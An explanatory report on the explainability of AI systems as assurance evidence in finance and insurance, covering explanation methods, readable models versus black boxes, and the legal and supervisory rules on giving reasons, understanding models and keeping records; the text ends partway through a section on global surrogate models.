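# Explainability of AI systems as assurance evidence: methods, substitutes and the claims they support

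## What does it mean to explain an AI system, and who needs the explanation?

Explainability is the extent to which someone can say why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produced a particular output. The question arises wherever organisations use software to score loan applications, price insurance or flag hospital patients as high-risk. A borrower who is refused a loan wants to know why. The bank's managers want to know how the system behaves in general and whether it will cope with a change in the economy, and the bank's supervisor wants to know whether anyone inside the bank understands it. Laws and supervisory rules back some of these demands.

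Researchers have built technical methods for explaining AI systems, but these methods have known faults. Organisations also offer substitutes for explanations, such as logs of what the system did or test results showing that it gives the same answer twice. Auditors and regulators read both the explanations and the substitutes as evidence. How much either is worth depends on what the reader wants to conclude from it.

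### From a formula to a black box

A *model* is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into an output. The inputs are its *features*, for instance a borrower's income and debts. A model can be very small. Take an imaginary lender that scores applicants with one line of arithmetic:

score = 20 + 10·I + 10·D + 20·I·D

Here I is 1 if the applicant has a high income and 0 if not, and D is 1 if the applicant has low debt and 0 if not. The lender approves any application that scores 50 or more. Only four kinds of applicant are possible:

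| Income | Debt | I | D | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | 0 | 0 | 20 | Refuse |
| High | High | 1 | 0 | 30 | Refuse |
| Low | Low | 0 | 1 | 30 | Refuse |
| High | Low | 1 | 1 | 60 | Approve |

The applicant to keep in mind has a high income and high debt. That application scores 30, and the lender refuses it.

Someone could have written that formula by hand, but most AI models are produced by *training*. Developers choose a general form with adjustable numbers (parameters), run a large set of past cases through it, and use an automatic procedure to adjust the numbers until the outputs match the known results closely enough. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021) point out in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that human choices shape the result throughout. For example, the developers of a self-driving car may accept many false alarms about pedestrians to miss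 fewer real pedestrians.

A *neural network* is a trained model made of layers of simple calculations, in which each layer works on the results of the one before. It commonly has thousands of parameters or more, and they interact, so the effect of one feature on the output depends on the values of the other features. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is a very large neural network trained on text at roughly the scale of the internet. OpenAI's GPT-3, now an old model, has 175 billion parameters. A large language model produces its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each at random from the most likely continuations, so the same question can get different answers.

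People call a model a *black box* when they cannot follow how it gets from its inputs to its output. One cause is complexity. An engineer can print every parameter of a neural network and still not know why it turned down a loan. Another cause is secrecy. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute at the Bank for International Settlements, cites a UK survey of financial firms in which half the respondents had only a partial understanding of the AI they used, because it came from third parties. A better contract may resolve the secrecy, but it does not make a model with 175 billion parameters easier to follow.

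### Explainability and interpretability

Specialists describe a black box as lacking explainability or interpretability, but they disagree about which term means what. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define explainability as the extent to which someone can explain a model's output to a human, which answers the question "why did the model produce this output?" They define interpretability as the extent to which a human can understand the model's inner workings, which answers the question "how did the model arrive at this output?"

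The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) assigns the questions the other way round in its *AI RMF 1.0*, a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. There, explainability concerns the mechanisms underlying a system's operation (the "how" question), and interpretability concerns what the output means given the system's purpose (the "why" question). A supplier who promises an "interpretable" model is therefore promising a view of its mechanisms in the Institute's usage, but something closer to a statement of reasons in NIST's, so a buyer would do well to ask which the supplier means. From here on, both words have the Institute's meaning.

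By that definition, anyone who can follow a model's inner workings can also explain its outputs. But people can often say something useful about why a model gave an output without being able to follow its workings. Explainability is also a matter of degree. A supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable may well conclude, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues put it, "yes, to a certain extent". How much explainability is enough depends on the use and on who is asking.

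### Kinds of explanation

Some models have *built-in* explanations. A decision tree, for example, is a set of if-then rules, and anyone who traces a case's path through them can see why the tree gave the result it did. For black-box models, people use *post hoc* explanations, which are accounts of an output that a separate method produces after developers have built the model.

A *feature attribution* scores how much each feature contributed to an output, relative to a *baseline*, which is a reference input or population. An insurer might use one to tell a customer that driving history accounted for 40% of the influence on a premium. A *surrogate model* is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one. Its *fidelity* is how closely its outputs match the original's over a stated set of inputs. A *counterfactual explanation* states a change to the input that would have changed the output.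 Language models can also supply text about themselves. A *rationale* is a set of reasons that the model writes for its answer, and a *reasoning trace* is the intermediate text that it writes before the answer.

Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers a single output, such as one refusal, while a *global* explanation covers the whole model's behaviour. Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, illustrate how much the two can differ. They trained a model to predict default using data on six million UK mortgages, then tested it from the outside to find what drove its prediction for each borrower. They averaged thousands of these local results to produce a global ranking of the drivers. The ranking looked reassuring because, with few exceptions, the main drivers were the same as in a simple linear model, and the age of the mortgage came top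 in both.

Then they plotted each borrower's interest rate against its influence on the predicted risk. The simple model's points formed a straight line, while the complex model's rose and fell with no simple shape. Extending the line shows what the simple model does at an interest rate of 10%, which is outside the plotted range, but the complex model would have to be tested there. A manager who had seen only the ranking could easily have thought the two models were nearly equivalent.

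An explanation of any kind can also be wrong about the model. *Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Suppose a bank's model marks an applicant down for living in a certain postcode, but the bank's letter gives a short credit history as the reason. The explanation is plausible because lenders do consider credit history, but it is unfaithful, and the applicant could not tell this from the letter.

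Pérez-Cruz and colleagues caution that a post hoc explanation may not match the model's actual decision, and that a misleading one can look sensible. They add that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also warn that a language model can produce text that resembles human reasoning but doesn't reflect how the model reached its conclusion. Readers can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but judging whether it is faithful requires some check against the model.

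### Who asks, and what they need

People want explanations for different reasons, and an explanation that satisfies one person can be useless to another. The technical specification on explainability from ISO (2025), the international standards body, starts from the objectives of different stakeholders. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues assign global explanations to developers, validators and regulators, and local ones to individual customers. This division is roughly right but leaves out a lot.

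Developers want to find and fix faults. They use global explanations to learn what drives the model's outputs in general and local explanations to learn why particular cases went wrong.

Validators judge whether a model is sound and suited to its purpose, and guidelines for financial firms require them to be independent of the people who developed it. They cannot make that judgement from accuracy figures alone. McDermid and colleagues describe two neural networks that predict whether an intensive-care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator in the next hour. Developers trained both on 1,839 patient admissions and tested them on 231 others. The networks were right 86.5% and 87.1% of the time, so their accuracy gives little reason to prefer one over the other.

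Feature attributions revealed a difference between the two networks. In the first, ethnicity, gender and age had almost no importance, and things a clinician would consider, such as how deeply the patient was breathing, carried more weight. In the second, age and gender counted for more. McDermid and colleagues caution that a near-zero score for gender does not make the first network less biased, because making a model blind to such characteristics rarely removes the risk of bias and sometimes increases it. The scores gave a reviewer questions to put to the developers, which the accuracy figures had not.

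Under most guidelines for financial firms, internal auditors assess whether the firm's arrangements for managing its models work in practice, mainly by checking records and whether people followed the rules. Under the International Association of Insurance Supervisors' (IAIS) *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), auditors and supervisors should both get much fuller technical information than customers do, such as how the insurer collected its data, which features mattered and why the insurer made its technical choices.

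Supervisors must decide whether a firm understands and controls its models well enough to keep using them. They also look for harm that no single customer could detect, such as discrimination across a portfolio or an insurer underpricing a risk for years without noticing. An accurate global explanation helps them find such harm, which individual refusal letters mostly don't reveal.

People affected by an output need much less detail, and they need it in plain language. IAIS suggests that an insurer might, on request, give policyholders a breakdown of the main factors behind their premium. The 2020 edition of the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection authority (PDPC), warns that technical explanations may not enlighten an ordinary person, and suggests telling a refused applicant how much lower their debt would have had to be for approval. Organisations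 do have grounds for withholding some details, since an insurer will detect less fraud if it tells the public exactly how its detection works.

People also need explanations at different times. A regulator deciding whether to approve a system needs one before anyone uses it, while a doctor weighing a model's advice needs one right away. After an accident, investigators need to explain an output that perhaps nobody questioned at the time.

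People affected by a decision may want to know whether it was justified, which is a separate matter from what caused it. A refused applicant who asks "why?" is often asking for that justification. Explanation methods can show that a feature influenced the model's output, but not that it should have. McDermid and colleagues conclude that the justification has to come from the people who chose the data, trained the model and decided to deploy it.

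### Assurance and its substitutes

*Assurance* is a reasoned, evidence-based conclusion about a system, given so that others can rely on it. It consists of a claim the organisation wants others to believe, the evidence it can present, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The argument is the part people most often leave out. An *assurance case* documents all three. Safety-critical industries use assurance cases to show why they believe a system is safe to deploy.

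Suppose the lender claims that every refused applicant receives the true reason for the refusal. As evidence, it produces 200 refusal letters that staff have compared with the model's calculations. The lender then has to show that the letters are representative, that the comparison would have caught a wrong reason, and that nobody has changed the model since. If any of these conditions fails, the letters don't support the claim, even if the reasons they give are correct.

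*Every Explanation Is a Simplification*, an essay in the AI assurance newsletter The Burden of Proof, observes that organisations under pressure to comply attach charts of feature attributions to their documentation, where the charts look like evidence. Every such chart simplifies the model and so leaves something out. According to the essay, a chart becomes evidence once someone has documented what the method assumes, where it fails and under what conditions it is valid. That standard seems reasonable, and meeting it takes much more work than producing the chart.

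Sometimes an organisation cannot give a direct account of its model and offers a *proxy mechanism* instead. This can be a surrogate model, which directly describes itself rather than the original, or a language model's written rationale. Logs and repeat tests can also serve as proxies. Logs provide *traceability*, the ability to reconstruct which data, model version, steps and people produced an output. Repeat tests measure *repeatability*, the degree to which a system gives the same output when the same input is run again under the same conditions.

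PDPC says that an organisation that cannot practicably explain a model can consider documenting the repeatability of its results instead, because some assurance of consistency could give users more confidence. It also says that repeatability is not equivalent to explainability. For highly complex systems, IAIS instead suggests guardrails or human oversight, which limit the damage a model can do but do not help explain why it produced a given output.

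If the imaginary lender ran the refused application a thousand times and got 30 every time, that would be decent evidence that the system treats the same application consistently, but the applicant still wouldn't know why they were refused.

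## What do laws, supervisors and standards ask for?

United States federal law entitles a refused credit applicant to specific reasons, so a lender could not comply by showing that its system gives the same score every time. European Union (EU) law gives people a right to an explanation of many automated decisions. Financial supervisors mostly ask instead that the firm itself understand and control its models. Other rules require records so that someone can reconstruct a decision later.

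These instruments also differ in how binding they are. A court or regulator can enforce a law. Supervisory guidance describes what a supervisor looks for. Its weight depends on what happens to a firm that ignores it, and in some countries very little happens. Technical standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, apply to creditors whether a loan officer or a neural network makes the decision. A creditor generally must tell the applicant the result within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses credit, it must either state its principal reasons or tell the applicant about the right to ask for them. It cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or that the refusal followed internal policy.

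The official commentary on Regulation B requires a creditor's stated reasons to accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, so a plausible but unfaithful reason breaks the rule. The creditor must not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see what it has to do with creditworthiness (the commentary's example is the age of a car). But the creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the residence was too short.

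The imaginary lender could therefore probably satisfy the rule by telling its applicant with a high income and high debt that it refused the loan because of their level of debt. It would not have to say how much less debt would have led to approval.

For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a refusal. The creditor can pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary also allows other methods.

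Both methods assume that each factor earns points of its own. Even the imaginary lender's formula does not quite meet this assumption, because it gives 20 points only to applicants with both a high income and low debt. For someone with a low income and high debt, the lender would have to decide how to split those points between the two factors before it could rank them as reasons. Complex models contain far more such interactions.

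The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, has addressed AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that creditors who use complex algorithms must still give applicants specific and accurate reasons, so a creditor cannot use its model's opacity as an excuse. In 2023 it added that a creditor cannot choose the closest item on the Bureau's sample form if that item does not reflect the actual reason.

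Circulars record the Bureau's reading of the law, and the Bureau can withdraw them. It withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single notice in May 2025, so a lender should check a circular's status before relying on it. The duty to give reasons comes from the Act and the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

### Rights to an explanation in Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, includes explanation in people's right of access to their own data. Under Article 15, they can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved in some automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences for them. This applies to decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. A refusal of credit can qualify, but a decision that a loan officer really makes, using a score as one input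 among several, generally does not.

The EU Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. An agency therefore cannot always avoid the duty by arguing that the lender made the final choice.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025, the same court set out what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit information company, rated the customer as not creditworthy enough. The customer asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, and the company resisted, partly by invoking trade secrets.

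The court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the customer how far a change in their data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

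A company that believes the information contains trade secrets must give it to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

Suppose the imaginary lender moved to Vienna. Sending the applicant its scoring formula would disclose everything about the model, but might still fail the court's test if the applicant could not follow it. The lender would come much closer to passing if it told the applicant that the system had used income and debt, and would have approved someone with the same income and low debt. The notice that names only "level of debt" would probably pass in the US, but it seems inadequate by comparison.

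Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain *high-risk* AI systems. This legal category includes systems for assessing people's creditworthiness and for pricing life and health insurance, but not motor insurance. People can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision if the decision significantly affects them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

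Unlike the GDPR right, the right in Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so it would cover a loan officer who considers a score and then decides. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR continues to govern fully automated cases. Article 86 also concerns the *role* of the system, and an organisation could describe that role correctly ("the officer saw the score and gave it considerable weight") while knowing little about how the model produced the score. The courts will have to decide how much more the article requires.

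The EU has postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, but it relies on the high-risk classification. A lender could reasonably plan for December 2027, but it would be taking a legal risk if it assumed that nobody could invoke the article earlier.

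The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since amended it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The amended law requires organisations that make significant decisions about people without meaningful human involvement to give them information about those decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the result. People will find it hard to contest a decision if they don't know the reasons for it.

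*Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020) is non-binding guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the Alan Turing Institute, a research body. The ICO has put it under review because of the 2025 Act. The guidance lists the reasons for a decision as only one of six things worth explaining. The other five are who is responsible, what data the organisation used, and what it did about fairness, about safety and performance, and about the system's wider impact. An organisation can explain most of those five without access to the model's workings.

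### What the organisation has to understand

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, to make the system transparent enough for the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system would be a deployer, and the article gives nothing directly to a borrower the bank refuses.

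The provider must supply instructions for use that cover the system's purpose, accuracy and limitations, and the circumstances in which it may create risks. The instructions must also describe the human oversight measures and, where applicable, any technical features that help to explain an output. Article 13 does not require any particular explanation method, so a provider could comply without offering feature attributions, provided that the deployer can interpret the output. Article 13 is one of the postponed duties and starts to apply in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

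US banking supervisors have taken a less demanding approach. From 2011, the main text on how banks should manage their models was SR 11-7, a Federal Reserve letter that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the federal supervisor of national banks, issued in parallel. On 17 April 2026, these two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced the new guidance, under which banks should still test models during development, validate that they are conceptually sound, compare their outputs with actual outcomes, and look into models they buy from vendors.

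The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories. This definition excludes simple arithmetic, so it might also exclude the imaginary lender's formula, especially if somebody wrote it by hand. The agencies also leave out generative AI (models that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that take actions for a user, such as making payments) because they consider both novel and quickly changing.

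Even within that scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC states that failing to comply will not lead to supervisory criticism. A bank would therefore be wrong to cite this guidance as evidence that its supervisor requires explainable models, and many of the models in question are outside its scope anyway.

The OCC partly filled this gap on 4 November 2026, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The OCC uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, following an executive order of that autumn. According to the OCC, the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems, because the April guidance already covers the rest. The framework has sixteen components, and the part on assurance consists of testing, documentation, vendor risk and internal audit.

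Explainability has a small place in the OCC's supervisory framework. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists it as one of several factors a bank could consider when classifying the risk of a use, alongside the consequences of a decision and whether anyone can reverse it. The framework puts more weight on consequences than on technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. The agent could do more damage even if it were fully explainable.

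Morrison Foerster also point out that the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable requirements for banks, and in summarizing it they repeatedly describe what a bank "may" do. Banks can still use it to see what an examiner might ask about. The framework does not change their other legal obligations, so a bank that used a language model to refuse credit applications would be outside the April guidance but would still have to give each applicant specific and accurate reasons under Regulation B.

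Canada has taken a broader approach. Guideline E-23, from the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), takes effect on 1 May 2027 and covers federally regulated banks and insurers. It expressly includes AI and machine learning models. Firms should know which models they have, rate the risk of each, and control each model from design through review and monitoring to retirement.

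Friesen (2026), in *Your AI made a decision, and Canadian regulators want to know how*, says firms have under a year to prove to regulators how their AI makes decisions. This describes the pressure fairly but slightly overstates the guideline, which covers managing model risk in general. A firm could have a complete inventory and a careful validation report for a model whose individual outputs it struggled to explain. The guideline is not a statute, but it has more force than the American text because OSFI supervises firms against it.

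Singapore has newer and broader guidelines on AI risk management, which the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). Firms should apply them in proportion to how they use AI. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect MAS's view of the firm's risk.

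The guidelines take effect in two stages. According to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, the expectations on oversight and risk management systems start on 7 October 2027, and those on capability and AI life cycle controls start on 7 October 2028. MAS's November 2025 release announcing the draft, reproduced in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025), lists transparency and explainability among the life cycle controls. If that grouping still holds, the explainability expectations start in 2028. Banks that use AI agents may get further guidance before then, since Tan reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on whether it would be useful.

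The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has written no rules specifically for AI. It expects firms to manage AI under existing rules, as the law firm Ropes & Gray explains. These include the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and a regime that makes individual senior managers accountable for their areas. Firms welcomed the absence of new rules but struggled to work out how the existing ones applied to AI. A parliamentary committee recommended that the FCA publish practical guidance by the end of 2026.

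The FCA responded on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice. A summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, in LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. The firm advises companies to compare their uses of AI with the examples and to be ready to produce evidence. The FCA can enforce the rules that the examples illustrate, though the examples of good practice are not rules themselves. In November, the FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) added expectations for firms and technology providers that deploy AI agents.

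### What an organisation has to keep

The AI Act sets more concrete duties on record-keeping than on explanation. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically while they operate, and providers and deployers must generally keep the logs they control for at least six months. Providers must also write technical documentation before they put a system on the market and keep that documentation for ten years afterwards. These duties start on the same postponed dates as those in Article 13.

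Regulation B requires US creditors to keep consumer applications, and the information they used to evaluate them, for 25 months after notifying the applicant. An examiner can use that file to compare a stated reason with the data behind it. But the file may not be enough to check the reason against the model if the creditor has since changed the model and kept no copy of the old version.

An organisation can meet duties of this kind without being able to explain its model's outputs. A log may record that version 3.2 of a model received an application at 10:14 and returned a score of 30, without recording why. Supervisors sometimes accept records and other controls as a way to manage risk where a direct explanation is impracticable, but this does not release a creditor from a statutory duty to give reasons.

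### What the standards offer

ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, a technical specification, describes methods for explaining machine learning models and AI systems, and how they apply over a system's life cycle. It can help an organisation choose a method that suits the people who need the explanation. It sets no score or threshold for calling a system "explainable". A buyer can learn something about a supplier's process from its claim to conform with the specification, but little about whether any given explanation is right.

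NIST offers a shorter text. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues propose that an explainable system should:

- supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes;
- make them understandable to the people who will use them;
- make them correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works;
- operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and when it has enough confidence in its output.

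The principles usefully separate whether people understand an explanation from whether it is faithful. An explanation's accuracy is also separate from the decision's accuracy, so a system could accurately explain a wrong output. But Phillips and colleagues set no minimum for any of the four principles, which are voluntary. Auditors conduct assurance engagements under a separate set of standards.

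### Which duties concern reasons, understanding and records

An organisation that must comply with several of these instruments can sort them by topic. The table gives start dates for duties or expectations that have not yet begun.

| Subject | Binding duties | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons given to a person | Regulation B (US); GDPR Article 15 (EU); UK data protection law; AI Act Article 86 (plan for December 2027) | ICO guidance, under review |
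| Understanding by the organisation that uses the model | AI Act Article 13 (December 2027 or August 2028) | US model risk guidance; OCC examiner framework; Guideline E-23 (May 2027); MAS guidelines (October 2027 and October 2028); FCA examples |
| Records | AI Act logs and documentation (December 2027 or August 2028); Regulation B retention | Documentation and inventories under the OCC framework and Guideline E-23 |

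Most binding duties in force today concern the reasons given to a person, and these duties also most clearly require faithfulness. Regulation B requires creditors to give the factors they actually considered, and the EU court requires companies to explain the procedure they actually applied. Neither prescribes a method for finding those factors in a complex model, or a test of whether the organisation has found the right ones. A lender that uses such a model has to choose a method itself and be able to defend the reasons it produces.

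## When is a simple model the explanation, and when is it only a stand-in?

A lender that must give the actual reasons for its model's decisions can do so most easily if the model is simple enough for staff to copy the reasons from the calculation. If the model is too complex for that, the lender can train a simple surrogate to imitate it and take the reasons from the surrogate. Both approaches may produce documents that look the same, such as a list of factors with points beside them. But the surrogate's points describe the surrogate, so someone has to show that they also hold for the model used to refuse the loan.

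### Models that people can read

A *scorecard* assigns points to a few facts and adds them up, so anyone can check the score by hand. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) reproduces a five-item scorecard, built by an algorithm, that predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Two or more prior arrests add one point, release between the ages of 18 and 24 adds another, and release at 40 or over subtracts one. Someone with only the first two items scores 2, which the card converts to a risk of 73.1%.

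A decision tree takes even less arithmetic. It needs only two questions to reproduce the imaginary lender's decisions. It first checks whether the applicant has low debt and refuses anyone who does not. It then checks whether the applicant has a high income and approves anyone who does. The applicant with a high income and high debt is refused at the first question, so the reason for the refusal is debt.

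A *generalised additive model* replaces the scorecard's fixed points with curves:

prediction = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here b is a constant, each x is the value of one feature, and each f is a curve that converts that value into a contribution. To read a prediction, a reviewer finds the height of each curve at the applicant's value and adds up the heights. If the model predicts a yes or no, a standard formula then converts the total into a probability. The curves can bend, so the predicted risk of default could fall steeply between ages 20 and 30 and then stay flat.

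An *explainable boosting machine* is an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by earlier trees. It usually also has terms for pairs of features, which software can draw as heat maps. The lender's formula is a tiny model of this kind, in which 10·I and 10·D each depend on one feature and 20·I·D is a pair term. Without a pair term, no additive model could reproduce the lender's scores.

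Pair terms can greatly improve accuracy. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, trained explainable boosting machines to predict demand for shared bicycles. Adding pair terms reduced the typical error from 99.8 to 49.4.

### What can still obscure a readable model

Size is the most obvious problem. The software's default setting in Koike's tests allows five pair terms for every feature, so a model of the bicycle data, which has 13 features, could have 13 curves and as many as 65 heat maps. Few reviewers would study them all. Koike also found that the curves can be too jagged to compare with what experts know, as happened with age and fare in a model of who survived the *Titanic*. Koike's alternative limits each pair term to a single smooth hill or valley. With 15 such terms, the error on the bicycle data was 66.0, so the model was easier to read but somewhat less accurate.

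Even when a model is long, the explanation for a single decision can be short. Rudin describes a model that refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of a list of conditions, such as a short credit history combined with at least one bad past trade. Even if the list had hundreds of conditions, the lender would only have to show the applicant one that applied, though the validator would still have to read the whole list.

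Correlated features cause a less visible problem. If two features nearly duplicate each other, training can put the weight on either one or split it between them with little effect on the predictions. Rudin points out that this happens even in ordinary linear models. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) similarly notes that additive models with similar accuracy can have noticeably different curves. Each curve correctly describes its own model but is poor evidence of how the feature relates to default in the world.

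A second tree for the lender's decisions could check income first and debt second, and still make exactly the same decisions as the first tree. But the reason given to an applicant with a low income and high debt would be debt under the first tree and income under the second, and each reason would be faithful to its own tree.

A model that just adds up points can still be hard to understand if it uses engineered features, which developers calculate from other data. For example, a scorecard might give 15 points for "a behaviour index above 0.7", where a separate model calculates the index from hundreds of bank transactions. A reader can check the addition without learning much about why an applicant didn't get those points.

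A readable model supports a strong claim about how much each factor contributed to an output, provided the features are meaningful and the model shown is the one in use. It does not establish that the factors cause default or that the lender was right to use them.

### Rudin's argument and the question of accuracy

Rudin argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards, partly because such explanations cannot be fully faithful. If a surrogate matched a black box perfectly, the black box would be unnecessary, so a surrogate for a black box that is still needed must be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the people who receive them cannot tell which.

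Rudin also argues that complicated models make human error more likely. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes more than 130 inputs. If staff mistyped 1% of them, more than half of the forms would contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also doesn't consider the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know they need to. The omission would be obvious to them in a five-item scorecard.

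Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth for data in tables with meaningful features. A real trade-off would be a serious objection to simple models, because a lender with worse predictions refuses more people who would have repaid. But a list of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and prior offences, was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model won one of the prizes, and Rudin reports that readable models predicted no worse than black boxes on the contest's data.

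However, COMPAS's failure to outperform three rules is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. Experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and Rudin says that people could probably read it if its owner published it.

Rudin argues more generally that a limited dataset usually permits many models of nearly equal accuracy. If those models are numerous and varied, people can probably read at least one of them. This is a reason to look for a readable model, but it doesn't guarantee that one exists for any particular task.

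Later comparisons give Rudin partial support. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. *TabArena* (2025), a larger benchmark for tabular data, gives him less. It rates models with Elo scores, as in chess. The best explainable boosting machine scored 1,292, against 1,532 for LightGBM, a popular black box made of many decision trees, and 1,569 for the top model. A 400-point lead corresponds to an expected win rate of 91% (*TabPFN-3*, 2026), so with a 240-point lead LightGBM should beat the explainable boosting machine about 80% of the time.

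The benchmark also measures how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset, because a win rate does not show the size of the wins. On average, it was 14.4% lower than the explainable boosting machine's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. This is a real gap, though many organisations could accept it.

The gap has probably grown since. The top method of the 99 on a November leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026) scored 1,957, although scores from different editions are not strictly comparable because they depend on which methods took part. Many newer competitors are *tabular foundation models*, large neural networks trained in advance for use on many different tables. *TabTune* (2025) puts their typical advantage over boosted trees such as LightGBM at 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy.

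But an average over many datasets may be a poor guide to any one of them. In a September 2026 study of screening for heart disease, *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, a readable model called an explainable boosting machine scored 0.8430 and the strongest foundation model scored 0.8440, a difference well within the 0.005 margin the researchers had set in advance. The readable model also processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while the foundation model took more than 19 minutes.

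Results vary partly because some data contain important interactions among three or more features. Additive models with only single-feature and pairwise terms miss these interactions, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that such models lose accuracy where the interactions dominate.

The choice of readable model matters too. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for short formulas tended to do best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently ahead on yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default. A lender that tried one decision tree and found it inaccurate would therefore have little evidence that it needs a black box.

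Rudin proposes that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate readable methods were on the same task. It seems sensible for a validator to ask for this, since it replaces a general argument about trade-offs with a figure for the model in question. If the black box is only slightly more accurate, the organisation should have to say why the difference justifies losing a direct explanation.

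Some tasks have no readable alternative to compare. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, points out that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli suggests having the language model extract facts from documents and a readable model reason from those facts. The readable model's reasoning would be open to inspection, but the language model could still misread a payslip, and Leonelli describes the connection between the two parts as an unsolved problem.

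### A surrogate for the whole model

An organisation that keeps its black box can build a *global surrogate*. It runs a set of inputs through the black box, records the outputs and trains a readable model to predict them. The surrogate should therefore copy the black box's mistakes as well as its successes. A surrogate that predicted actual defaults more accurately than the black box might be a better model, but it would be a worse surrogate because its outputs would differ from the black box's.

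Fidelity measures how closely the surrogate matches the original model. For decisions, it can be the share of cases in which the two models agree. For scores, a common measure is the share of the variance in the original model's scores (their spread around the average) that the surrogate reproduces. Either figure means little without a description of the inputs used to calculate it.

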